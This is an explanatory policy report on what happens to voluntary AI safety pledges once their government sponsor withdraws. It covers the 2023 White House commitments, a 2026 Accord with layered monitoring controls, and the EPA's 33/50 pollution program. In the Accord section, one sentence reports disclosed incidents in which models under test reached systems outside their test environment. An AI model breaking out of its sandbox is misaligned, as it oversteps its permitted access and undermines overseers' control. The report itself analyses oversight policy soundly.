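# What Happens to Voluntary AI Safety Pledges After Their Government Sponsor Withdraws

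## The AI pledges and the government's withdrawal

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen technology companies made a set of promises about artificial intelligence (AI) at the request of President Joe Biden's White House, which announced them. The companies agreed to test their models for dangers, guard them against theft, mark the pictures and sound the models generate, and publish reports on what the models can and cannot do. No law required this. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies) at the centre of Biden's AI policy. His administration never cancelled the companies' promises, which still stand on paper.

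Washington still relies mainly on promises in AI policy, so it matters whether firms keep them after the government stops asking about them. Governments have set up, neglected and abandoned similar schemes in other fields, including pollution control, and researchers have measured what some of the firms did next.

### What a sponsor supplies

In a voluntary program, firms promise to act in ways the law does not require, and they face no legal penalty if they break the promise. The sponsor is the government body that invites, publicises or monitors these promises. It can also provide a place for competitors to meet and a regulatory threat, which is the chance, as firms see it, that a binding rule will follow if voluntary action fails.

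The Biden White House gave the pledges a lot of publicity. For the second group of signatories, it brought in the Secretary of Commerce and the White House chief of staff, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It also made the threat of regulation explicit. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which set out the first round of pledges, describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Congress was busy with AI at the time, and Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) reported that people saw the pledges as a "bridge" to government action.

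Competitors who share information risk trouble under antitrust law. Ee and O'Brien suggested in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that endorsement from the White House might ease that worry. Five days after the first announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

Nobody created a mechanism to check whether the companies implemented their pledges or to report on this to the public, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

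Although the pledges carried no legal penalty of their own, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices and has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned signatories of this risk. The FTC's power comes from its own statute, so it did not depend on who was president or whether the White House still supported the pledges.

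### The eight commitments

In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangers, a practice that the industry calls red-teaming. The dangers include help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias.
2. Work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that they would set up or join.
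3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and from insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and pictures, and tools to check whether a given item came from the company's own system.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model on its abilities, its limits, its proper and improper uses, and the results of safety tests.
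7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias, and protect privacy and children.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI.

The commitments differ a good deal in how easily a company could be caught breaking them. Anyone can see whether a report came out with a new model, but the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", part of the seventh commitment, is hard to break. Ee and O'Brien also noticed that the commitment on marking content leaves out text, that there is no rule for when a company may release a model's weights for anyone to download, and that the decision to release a model isn't tied to the results of red-teaming. A company could therefore find a serious danger, publish the model anyway and still have kept its word on testing.

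Seven companies signed the pledges on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

Both 2023 texts contain the same sentence on duration, in which the companies "intend" their promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" take effect. The clause gives no calendar date and mentions no president or administration, so a change of government does not end the commitments under their own terms. However, "intend" is weaker than "will", and the clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could one day argue that a state or foreign law had released it.

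The two rounds covered different models. The July text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied instead to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had itself produced, so it covered each company's new best model, however far behind the leaders. The change made sense for the newcomers, because under the July wording a company whose best new model still trailed GPT-4 would have promised almost nothing about it.

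For the first seven companies, the scope of the pledges depends largely on what "current" means. If it means the frontier of July 2023, practically every major model released since then is in scope. If the frontier moves, only a model that takes the overall lead on release is in scope, and a company in second place does not have to publish a report. Either way, the limit applies to five of the eight commitments (red-teaming, weights, bounties, marking and public reports), and the other three do not depend on particular models.

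The September text also allows more exceptions. Companies need to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law and a company's contracts.

### The order of October 2023 and its revocation

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. According to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, the order applied mainly to the government itself. Its one binding requirement for industry was that companies submit safety test results to the government. The White House presented the order and the voluntary commitments as parts of one structure. When Apple signed the commitments in July 2024, the White House said that the order had "built on" them and that Apple's signature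 further cemented them.

Trump had campaigned on repealing the order. Between the election and the inauguration, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the pledges. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or about working with the new administration, and FedScoop printed no answer from the remaining seven. Only three of the sixteen gave clear answers, but companies waiting to learn what a new president wanted had reason to say little, whatever they planned to do.

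Executive Order 14148 revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as a presidential letter to the Speaker of the House confirms (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the revocation halted proposed rulemaking and the requirement to submit test results. Federal agencies had already finished much of the order's other work, such as reports and recommendations, which was likely to stay in place unless they replaced it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, told the IAPP that the industry had long argued that companies could adopt many principles of AI governance voluntarily, and that the country was now in a "live experiment" to test this.

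The new administration said nothing about the commitments themselves, and as Wang and colleagues observe, nobody undid them. One reason may be that there was little to undo. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but these promises belonged to the companies. To cancel them formally, the new administration would have had to announce that the program was over or that it released the signatories, and it did neither. The texts remain online on the archived Biden White House website, under a banner that describes the material as "frozen in time".

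### New promises in 2026

The Trump administration returned to voluntary programs a little over sixteen months after the revocation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This part of the order may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval.

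CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the immediate cause was concern about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from the public because it could expose weaknesses in computer systems. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days of access, and technology companies had pushed for 14. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the draft and the final order forbade this.

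The order overlaps with the 2023 promise to share information with governments but does not mention the 2023 commitments. It refers to the previous administration only to say that Trump had slashed the "bureaucratic constraints" it placed on AI developers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.) Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The text is short: AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) put it at under 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

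- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
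- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone above and sees that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The concern about models breaking into other systems arose because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed recent incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

The initiative seems to have come from industry at least as much as from the sponsor. According to reports collected in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft before the White House lunch at which the executives agreed to it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties or timetable. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard,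 2026) noted that the companies were already doing some of what it called for or had promised it before.

The regulatory threat behind the Accord is weaker than the one in 2023. The Biden text called for new laws and enforcement. One sentence in the Accord says it "may make sense" over time to turn the steps into law. On the day it was signed, Trump said the government would not support calls for "guardrails" on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the pact was only "a start", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Trump adviser David Sacks as treating the matter as settled.

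The Accord did soon acquire something that the 2023 commitments never had, a standing body to follow it up. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported. It adopted a charter in the middle of the month, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six signatories and the White House published dates:

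| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for putting technical safety controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into effect inside the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and examine compliance |

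*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) set out these dates on 6 December, before any of them had arrived. The pledges were still voluntary, and nothing set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. The promise about the board is even weaker, because the companies agreed that they "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

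### The eleven companies outside the Accord

Five of the six Accord signatories were among the sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments. The other eleven did not sign the Accord. The sixth signatory, SpaceX, signed through Musk, whose company xAI never publicly joined the earlier program.

| Joined the 2023 commitments | Signed the 2026 Accord | Did not sign the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Amazon, Inflection, Microsoft |
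| September 2023 | Nvidia | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| July 2024 | None | Apple |

Amazon and Microsoft are surprising absences from the list, because Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, were both at the lunch. The list may grow, since Zuckerberg described the Accord as something "the whole industry could come to".

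The eleven companies have lost the sponsor of their 2023 commitments, though parts of that role may remain. Any of them that builds a sufficiently capable model can use the access arrangement in the June 2026 order, but that program covers cyber risk and nothing else on the 2023 list. Amazon and Microsoft can meet through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group with no government behind it. The other nine were not among the six members that Wang and colleagues listed. The FTC keeps its power over deceptive promises, but no federal body appears to be asking Adobe about its watermarks or Cohere about its red-teaming as a matter of the 2023 commitments.

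The other five are only partly better off. They have an active sponsor, but for a different set of promises. Both programs include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, with some role for outsiders in that testing. The Accord's four layers do not include public reports on each new model, marks on AI-generated pictures, bounties for people who find flaws, or research on bias. Under the Accord, the external auditor reports to a committee of the board, whereas the 2023 commitments had the company report to the public. If Google stopped publishing safety reports, it would break a 2023 promise but might still comply fully with the Accord.

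Comparing the five companies with the eleven would give a misleading estimate of the effect of having a sponsor, because the companies were not assigned to the two groups at random. Those that signed may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how they treat older promises.

### Five ways a sponsor can leave

Sponsor withdrawal means the sponsor ends, abandons or stops attending to a program, but nobody formally cancels the firms' promises. It can happen in at least five ways, which leave firms in quite different positions.

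In a *planned end*, the program reaches a date or target that everyone knew from the start, so firms can regard the promise as fulfilled and stop with little shame. *Cancellation by a new administration* is abrupt and public. It ends the sponsor's attention and signals to firms that a binding rule has become less likely. In *replacement by law*, the promise lapses because the conduct has become compulsory, and a firm that carries on may simply be obeying the law. In a *handover*, another body, such as an industry association or a non-profit, takes over the program, and monitoring and meetings can continue under a new name. *Neglect* involves no identifiable decision. Officials stop calling meetings and asking questions, but the promise formally remains in place.

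The 2023 commitments fell into neglect after Trump cancelled the executive order that the Biden White House had described as built on them. He left the commitments themselves in place. They had no end date, so this was not a planned end. It was not a handover either, since the Accord has different terms and leaves out eleven of the sixteen companies, and the Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023, when the sponsor was still fully engaged. The duration clause provided for replacement by law, which has happened in some places. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, now requires the makers of the most powerful models to test them and report incidents, but the federal rules that the Biden White House had in mind never came.

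The government's neglect of the pledges is hard to study because it has no exact date. The best available marker is 20 January 2025, when the new administration revoked the executive order and made its attitude plain. The companies lost less than a full sponsor that day, because monitoring of the pledges had never begun and the leading developers already had their own forum. They did lose official attention and, above all, the prospect that federal rules would follow.

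## Theory: why a firm would keep or drop a pledge

Whether a firm keeps a pledge after the sponsor withdraws depends on why it made the pledge. Economists and political scientists have studied voluntary pledges since the 1990s, mostly those about factory pollution. Their three main explanations are that firms volunteer to head off regulation, to win customers, or to belong to a program whose reputation benefits its members. Most of this work is about why firms sign up, but each explanation also implies something about whether they will keep the pledge once the sponsor has gone.

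### Heading off regulation

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled a regulator and a polluting firm negotiating pollution cuts when legislation might follow if the talks fail. They found that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that leaves both sides better off. The firm generally agrees to a larger cut when legislation is more likely. By the same logic, a firm that sees almost no chance of a law has little reason to offer anything.

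In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) model a threat of regulation that comes from consumers. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, consumers and firms lobby against each other, and the result determines the legal standard. The firms then produce and sell their goods.

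Firms can head off a law with a weaker voluntary measure because campaigning for the law is costly for consumers. Suppose, in simplified numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to consumers but would cost them 4 to win. They would settle for a voluntary cleanup worth a little over 6, which is cheaper for the firms than the law. If the campaign would cost consumers more than the law is worth, firms can avoid the law without doing anything. If campaigning costs very little, firms may have to do so much to prevent it that they would rather fight the law.

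Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states between 1987 and 1992, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. For each extra member per thousand residents, releases per dollar of output were lower by about 5% of the average. This fits the theory, but people who join conservation groups may also pressure companies as customers or neighbors. Maxwell and colleagues also treated the 17 chemicals as unregulated, whereas Coglianese and Nash (2008) report in *Government Clubs* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed or issued rules aimed at almost every one of them between 1988 and 1991. Companies may therefore have made some of the "voluntary" reductions to prepare for upcoming rules.

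If the threat of regulation disappears when the sponsor withdraws, these models predict less new voluntary action. Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms can't reverse their existing cleanup, for example because they have built it into their factories or signed away the right to clear-cut a forest. The strategy depends on this assumption, because campaigners would have no reason to stop campaigning if firms could start polluting again the next day. The theory therefore predicts that firms keep the equipment they have installed but add nothing to it. It gives much less reason to expect a firm to keep a promise that it has to carry out again every year, such as testing each new AI model, because a firm that made the promise out of fear of regulation has no reason to continue once that fear is gone.

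But a weaker threat can sometimes lead to more voluntary action. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models an industry that can do just enough voluntarily to keep a campaign group from pushing for a law. When the law is unlikely to pass, a small effort is enough. When it is nearly certain to pass, the industry has to do a lot, but this still costs less than complying with the law. In between, the industry may prefer to do nothing and risk the law passing. Suppose the law would require a cleanup of 0.5 on the model's scale and campaigning would cost the group 0.05. The formulas then give a voluntary cleanup of about 0.17 if the law has a 15% chance of passing, none at 50%, and about 0.44 at 80%. A sponsor's departure could therefore either discourage new pledges or encourage modest ones, depending on how strong the threat was before. The model again treats voluntary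 action as irreversible, so it is of little use for predicting whether firms keep old promises.

Besides the sponsor, Congress, a state or a foreign government could also threaten legislation. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats the probability of legislation as partly dependent on lobbying, so firms can work to weaken the threat themselves. Pledges can also weaken it. In experiments described in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules, most of all when every company in the industry had joined. If pledges reduce demand for regulation, firms may have some reason to keep them after the sponsor leaves, because visible failures could revive that demand.

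Many government programs never had much of a threat behind them. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, trace a group of US climate programs to 1993, when President Bill Clinton's proposed energy tax failed in Congress and his administration turned to voluntary measures. None of the EPA officials they interviewed mentioned regulatory threats as important to the creation of such programs. Lyon and Maxwell argue that companies joined for the publicity and technical help, which amounted to a small subsidy. Johnson & Johnson, for instance, got seminars on efficient lighting, free software for comparing electric motors, and an EPA representative to help with its plans. When the sponsor of such a program leaves, firms lose the help and publicity but still save electricity with the efficient lights they have already installed.

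### Winning customers

Some firms behave well because their customers will pay for it. In Arora and Gangopadhyay's (1995) model, as Maxwell and colleagues summarize it, firms voluntarily cut pollution to attract "green" consumers. This incentive doesn't require the government, so a firm should continue to behave well after the sponsor leaves, as long as customers still care and can still tell which firms do.

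The second condition is harder to meet. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) studies a monopolist that chooses how environmentally friendly to make its product. The firm may choose low quality if it deals with consumers only once, but it may keep quality high to build a reputation if it deals with them repeatedly. A reputation is worth building only if customers eventually learn how the firm behaved, and they may learn this from a sponsor that publishes results or inspects members. If they do, the sponsor's departure leaves them with less influence over the firm, even if they care just as much about its behavior.

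Customers also differ in how much they care. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) cites a study in which women were more likely to buy clothes when told the clothes were made under a program to reduce water pollution. The information had no effect on men or on shoppers at outlet stores. A business choosing an AI model can read its safety report but cannot easily judge how well the developer protects the model's weights from theft. The customer theory therefore gives more reason to expect firms to keep publishing safety reports than to expect good security.

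### Membership of a club

Potoski and Prakash compare voluntary programs to clubs. A member's main obligation is to do what the program requires, and in return it can use the program's name. Only members can use the name, and one member's use doesn't leave less of it for the others. The name is valuable because outsiders find it hard to verify a company's claims about itself, and the name of a credible program can make all its members' claims easier to believe.

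Voluntary programs are vulnerable to what Potoski and Prakash call shirking, when a firm uses the program's name without doing the required work. If enough members shirk, the name is no longer evidence that a firm does the work. Programs can prevent shirking with outside audits, public disclosure and penalties, and a respected sponsor makes the name more credible. If the sponsor leaves, the program may lose both these safeguards and the added credibility.

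The program's name will keep some value for a while because reputations change slowly, so a firm can stop following the rules and still benefit from membership. Leaving openly is less attractive, because customers and activists may punish a firm that quits, and some of what it has spent on meeting the program's rules may be useless elsewhere. The club theory therefore predicts few announced exits and a good deal of quiet shirking, unless another credible body takes over the checks.

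Some clubs have little reputation to lose because membership is weak evidence of how a firm behaves. The 33/50 program, one of the EPA's best-known voluntary schemes, asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. According to Coglianese and Nash, a company could join by sending a short letter promising to reduce at least one of the chemicals by any amount. The head of the EPA then signed a certificate of appreciation for the company, and the agency did not check whether it kept the promise. The 2023 AI commitments were more detailed but also went unchecked.

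Governments can also offer rewards that other sponsors can't. The EPA's Performance Track program gave its members less frequent reporting requirements and more flexible air permits (Innes and Sam 2008). If an industry association took over a program like that, it could keep the name and organize audits, but it could not change anyone's permit.

### A condition for keeping a pledge

The three theories can all be true of the same firm. A simple condition combines them. A firm keeps a pledge while

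**C ≤ B + R + (p × L)**

C is the running cost of doing what the firm pledged over some period, such as a year. B is the private benefit, including savings, sales to customers who care about the pledge, and any value the program's name has without the sponsor. R is the value of the sponsor's recognition and help. The last term is the regulatory threat, where p is the probability that a binding rule will follow if the firm drops the pledge, and L is what that rule would cost the firm.

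The following numbers are invented to show how the condition works.

| | With the sponsor | After withdrawal | After withdrawal, if most of the cost was a one-time investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit (B) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sponsor's recognition (R) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulatory threat (p × L) | 0.2 × 25 = 5 | 0.04 × 25 = 1 | 0.04 × 25 = 1 |
| Total benefit | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Running cost (C) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
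| Decision | Keep | Drop | Keep |

In the first column, the firm gains 2 by keeping the pledge. Losing the recognition alone would reduce the total benefit to 9, and losing most of the threat alone would reduce it to 8, so either would be enough to make the firm drop the pledge. After withdrawal, the firm loses 5 by keeping the pledge, even though its customers and technology haven't changed.

The last column differs only in when the firm pays. Once a company has bought equipment or developed a tool, it can't get the money back by abandoning the pledge, so it weighs the benefits of keeping the pledge only against the cost of continuing. This lasts until the equipment needs replacing, when the firm faces the full cost again without the sponsor.

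If the private benefit (B) alone covers the running cost (C), the firm would probably have behaved the same way without a pledge. In the last column B is 4 and C is 3, so the firm no longer needs outside encouragement, though it may have needed the sponsor's encouragement to make the original investment. Someone who sees only that a firm still keeps its pledge can't tell whether the program changed its behavior years ago or never mattered.

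The condition ignores cases where fear of regulation gives a firm no reason to keep its pledge, either because a law is coming whatever the firm does or because the firm is too small to affect the outcome. It also leaves out a third option besides keeping or dropping the pledge. A firm that has made a vague promise can spend less on the work and still say it has kept its word. The vaguer the wording, the more likely a firm is to scale back its pledge before dropping it.

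### When a rival drops out

A threat aimed at a whole industry gives each firm a reason to leave the effort to others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each earn 100 with no environmental policy. A regulator wants a certain total cut in pollution and will impose a tax if the firms don't achieve it voluntarily. If both take part, each earns 96. If only one does, it makes the entire cut and earns 84, while the other still earns 100. If neither takes part, the tax leaves each with 64. A firm would rather leave the cut to its rival, but it will make the entire cut itself if the alternative is the tax, so the stable outcome is that exactly one firm takes part.

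Without the tax, both firms can earn 100 by doing nothing, so neither has a reason to take part. Participation can also end if the tax only becomes less likely. The tax would cost a firm 36, and making the whole cut alone costs it 16, so in this example the last participant drops out when the probability of the tax falls below about 44%.

Competition can also make a pledge more expensive to keep. A company that spends two months testing a model loses little if its rival does the same, but may lose customers if the rival releases immediately. Suppose that after the sponsor withdraws, keeping the pledge still brings a firm benefits worth 5, as in the example above. The running cost is 3 if the rival also keeps the pledge and 7 if it doesn't. A firm that drops the pledge while its rival keeps it wins sales worth 1. The numbers are again invented, and each cell gives the first firm's net gain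 and then the second's.

| | Second firm keeps | Second firm drops |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| First firm drops | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

Once the sponsor leaves, each firm does best by keeping the pledge if the other keeps it and dropping it if the other drops it. Both outcomes are stable, so the pledge may survive for years and then collapse when one firm drops it. While the sponsor was present and the benefits were worth 12, a firm that kept the pledge would have gained 9 if its rival kept it too and 5 if it didn't, so it had no reason to drop out in either case.

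Whether a pledge lasts depends largely on how much a firm gains by being the first to drop it. If that firm won sales worth 3 instead of 1, each firm would want to drop the pledge even if the other kept it, and the pledge would not last. But a firm with an unusually valuable reputation for safety might keep its pledge even if no other firm did. AI companies evidently worry that rivals will drop out first, since some have adopted clauses that let them relax safeguards if rivals do.

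Firms can reduce the danger by coordinating. Maxwell and colleagues show that firms that choose their voluntary efforts together can sometimes prevent regulation when firms acting separately would fail, and they argue that antitrust law should allow such cooperation. A sponsor's meetings can give competitors some confidence that the others are keeping their pledges. An industry forum could take over the meetings, but unless it also checks what its members do, a company may not learn that a rival has dropped a pledge until the company starts losing business.

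### Staff, routines and expectations

Firms don't constantly reassess whether each pledge is worth keeping. *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016), a study of the 33/50 program after it ended, gives several reasons why a firm might carry on. The firm may have trained staff, improved its internal audits and found more ways to cut pollution than it had time to use before the deadline. Some of its managers may now have a stake in the work. Customers may have come to expect the new conduct, and the firm may have learned that a good environmental image is worth more than it had thought. Competition among former members to look greener than one another can also encourage them to continue.

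Trained staff and established routines lower the running cost of a pledge, while customers' expectations raise its private benefit. Both changes can begin during the program and last after the sponsor leaves. They take time to develop, so a program that lasted many years should have a larger lasting effect than one that lasted only a few. The AI commitments were at most a year and a half old when the new administration took office.

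Hoang and colleagues also give reasons to expect firms to stop. Members no longer receive recognition from the EPA. Any that joined as a kind of insurance, hoping the agency would think better of them when something went wrong, have lost that protection. Members may also have made the cheap improvements first, leaving only expensive ones. That would be a reason to stop improving, but not to undo a cheap change that already works. This last reason matters more for AI developers, who can't rely on last year's tests when they release a more capable model.

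### Predictions for one-time and recurring costs

The theories disagree most about promises that firms have to pay for again and again.

| What keeps the firm to its pledge | If the cost was mostly one-time | If the cost recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of regulation | The firm keeps what it has built but adds little | The conduct declines soon after the threat does |
| Customers | The conduct continues | The conduct continues where customers can see it and declines where they can't |
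| The program's name | The conduct continues, and the firm goes on using the name | The firm uses the name but does less of the work, and few firms formally leave |
| Rivals' restraint | A rival's exit makes little difference | Firms hold out until one drops the pledge, and then others follow |
| Staff and routines | The conduct continues until equipment needs replacing | The conduct fades gradually as trained people leave and budgets come up for renewal |

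Few of the 2023 AI commitments involve only a one-time expense. Joining a forum for sharing information comes close, although using it takes continued effort. A tool for marking AI-generated pictures may be expensive to develop but fairly cheap to run. Protecting model weights requires both an initial investment and constant upkeep. Companies have to repeat red-teaming and public reporting for each significant new model, so these promises should be most at risk when a sponsor withdraws. If companies keep their promises to protect their reputations, the reports should be more likely to continue than the testing behind them, because customers can see the reports.

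## Measurements after the end of the EPA's 33/50 program

The EPA's 33/50 program on toxic chemicals is the closest thing to a test of what firms do after a sponsor leaves. The agency closed it in 1995, but the law still required industrial plants to report their toxic releases every year, so researchers could follow members and non-members for another 18 years. Relative to other plants, participating plants kept the reductions they had made during the program. How much the program contributed to those reductions is much less certain.

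### The program and its planned end

The EPA launched the 33/50 program in 1991 to cut national releases of 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead, mercury and several solvents, from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Each company could set its own target and decide how to reach it. Hoang and colleagues note that the agency assured companies it would not penalize them for staying out or for missing the goals.

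In its final report on the program, the EPA (1999) counted 10,167 eligible companies. It had contacted about 7,500 of them, and 1,294 had joined. Hoang and colleagues give slightly different totals, with over 8,000 invited and almost 1,200 joining. The members included many of the biggest polluters and accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases.

National releases of the 17 chemicals fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, so the program met its final goal a year early. The EPA's totals include waste that plants sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The table breaks the totals down by company, in millions of pounds.

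| Companies | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | 1996 | Change, 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members that met their pledge | 675 | 526 | 182 | 164 | −10% |
| Members that missed their pledge | 104 | 88 | 89 | 85 | −4% |
| Members with no pledge the EPA could measure | 156 | 129 | 66 | 53 | −19% |
| Non-members | 562 | 522 | 335 | 298 | −11% |

From 1988 to 1995, members' releases fell by 64% and non-members' by 40%. Some of that difference predates the program. Between 1988 and 1990, the companies that later joined cut their releases by about 20%, while the others cut theirs by 7%. Because the EPA measured progress from 1988, members got credit for cuts they had made before the EPA invited them to join.

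Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure, 186 fell short. Together, those 186 had promised to cut 54 million pounds but cut 14 million, all of it by 1990.

The EPA declared the program a success when it ended. The agency had always meant it to be temporary, so a company that let its releases rise again in 1996 would not have broken a promise.

Members also lost less than it might seem when the program closed. The EPA still inspected the same plants and ran other voluntary programs. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found evidence that inspectors had gone easier on members, although the agency had officially ruled out such favors. Companies that had recently faced enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. A company that had joined to stay on good terms with the EPA still had reason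 to keep its releases low after 1995. Members seem to have had little publicity to lose, since Innes and Sam saw few signs that the wider public had noticed them, and even a researcher needed some effort to get the list of names.

### Records that continued after 1995

Researchers can study what happened after 33/50 ended because of a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). By law, plants above a certain size must report their toxic releases to it each year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary program. The first reports cover 1987, four years before 33/50 began. Researchers therefore have a baseline, non-members to compare with members, and a record that continued after the program closed. If the EPA had collected figures only from members, as a condition of membership, the record would probably have stopped in 1995.

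The data have weaknesses. Plants report their own figures and can revise them for any past year. The program also did not count waste that a plant sent for recycling or burned for energy, so a plant could reach its target without producing less waste.

Releases kept falling in the first year after the program closed. Even the companies that had met their pledges, and so could most easily have let their releases rise, cut them by another 10%. The EPA pointed out that total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by almost 11% that year, while releases of other chemicals in the database barely changed.

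But that comparison is weak evidence of the effect of membership, because non-members' releases of the same 17 chemicals fell just as fast. One reason for the decline was a ban on the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which the United States stopped producing by 1 January 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Releases of this solvent fell from 25 million to 10 million pounds in 1996, accounting for about a fifth of that year's total decline.

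### Comparing members with non-members

Hoang and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of membership from causes that affected all plants. Their data covered about 20,000 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2013. As an invented example of the method, suppose member plants released an average of 100 units a year before a program and 50 afterward, while other plants fell from 80 to 60.

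1. Work out the change among members. Their releases fell to 50% of the earlier level.
2. Work out the change among non-members. Theirs fell to 75% of the earlier level.
3. Assume that members would have followed the same path as non-members if the program had never existed. Their releases would then have fallen from 100 to 75. This is the counterfactual.
4. Compare the actual figure with the counterfactual. Members released 50 units instead of 75, so the estimated effect of the program is a cut of one third.

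The two groups can start from different levels, because the method compares only changes. It also removes the effect of anything that changes both groups' releases by the same proportion, such as a recession. But the estimate depends on the assumption in the third step, which economists call parallel trends. If members would have cut their releases faster than the other group even without the program, the estimate wrongly includes that difference in the program's effect.

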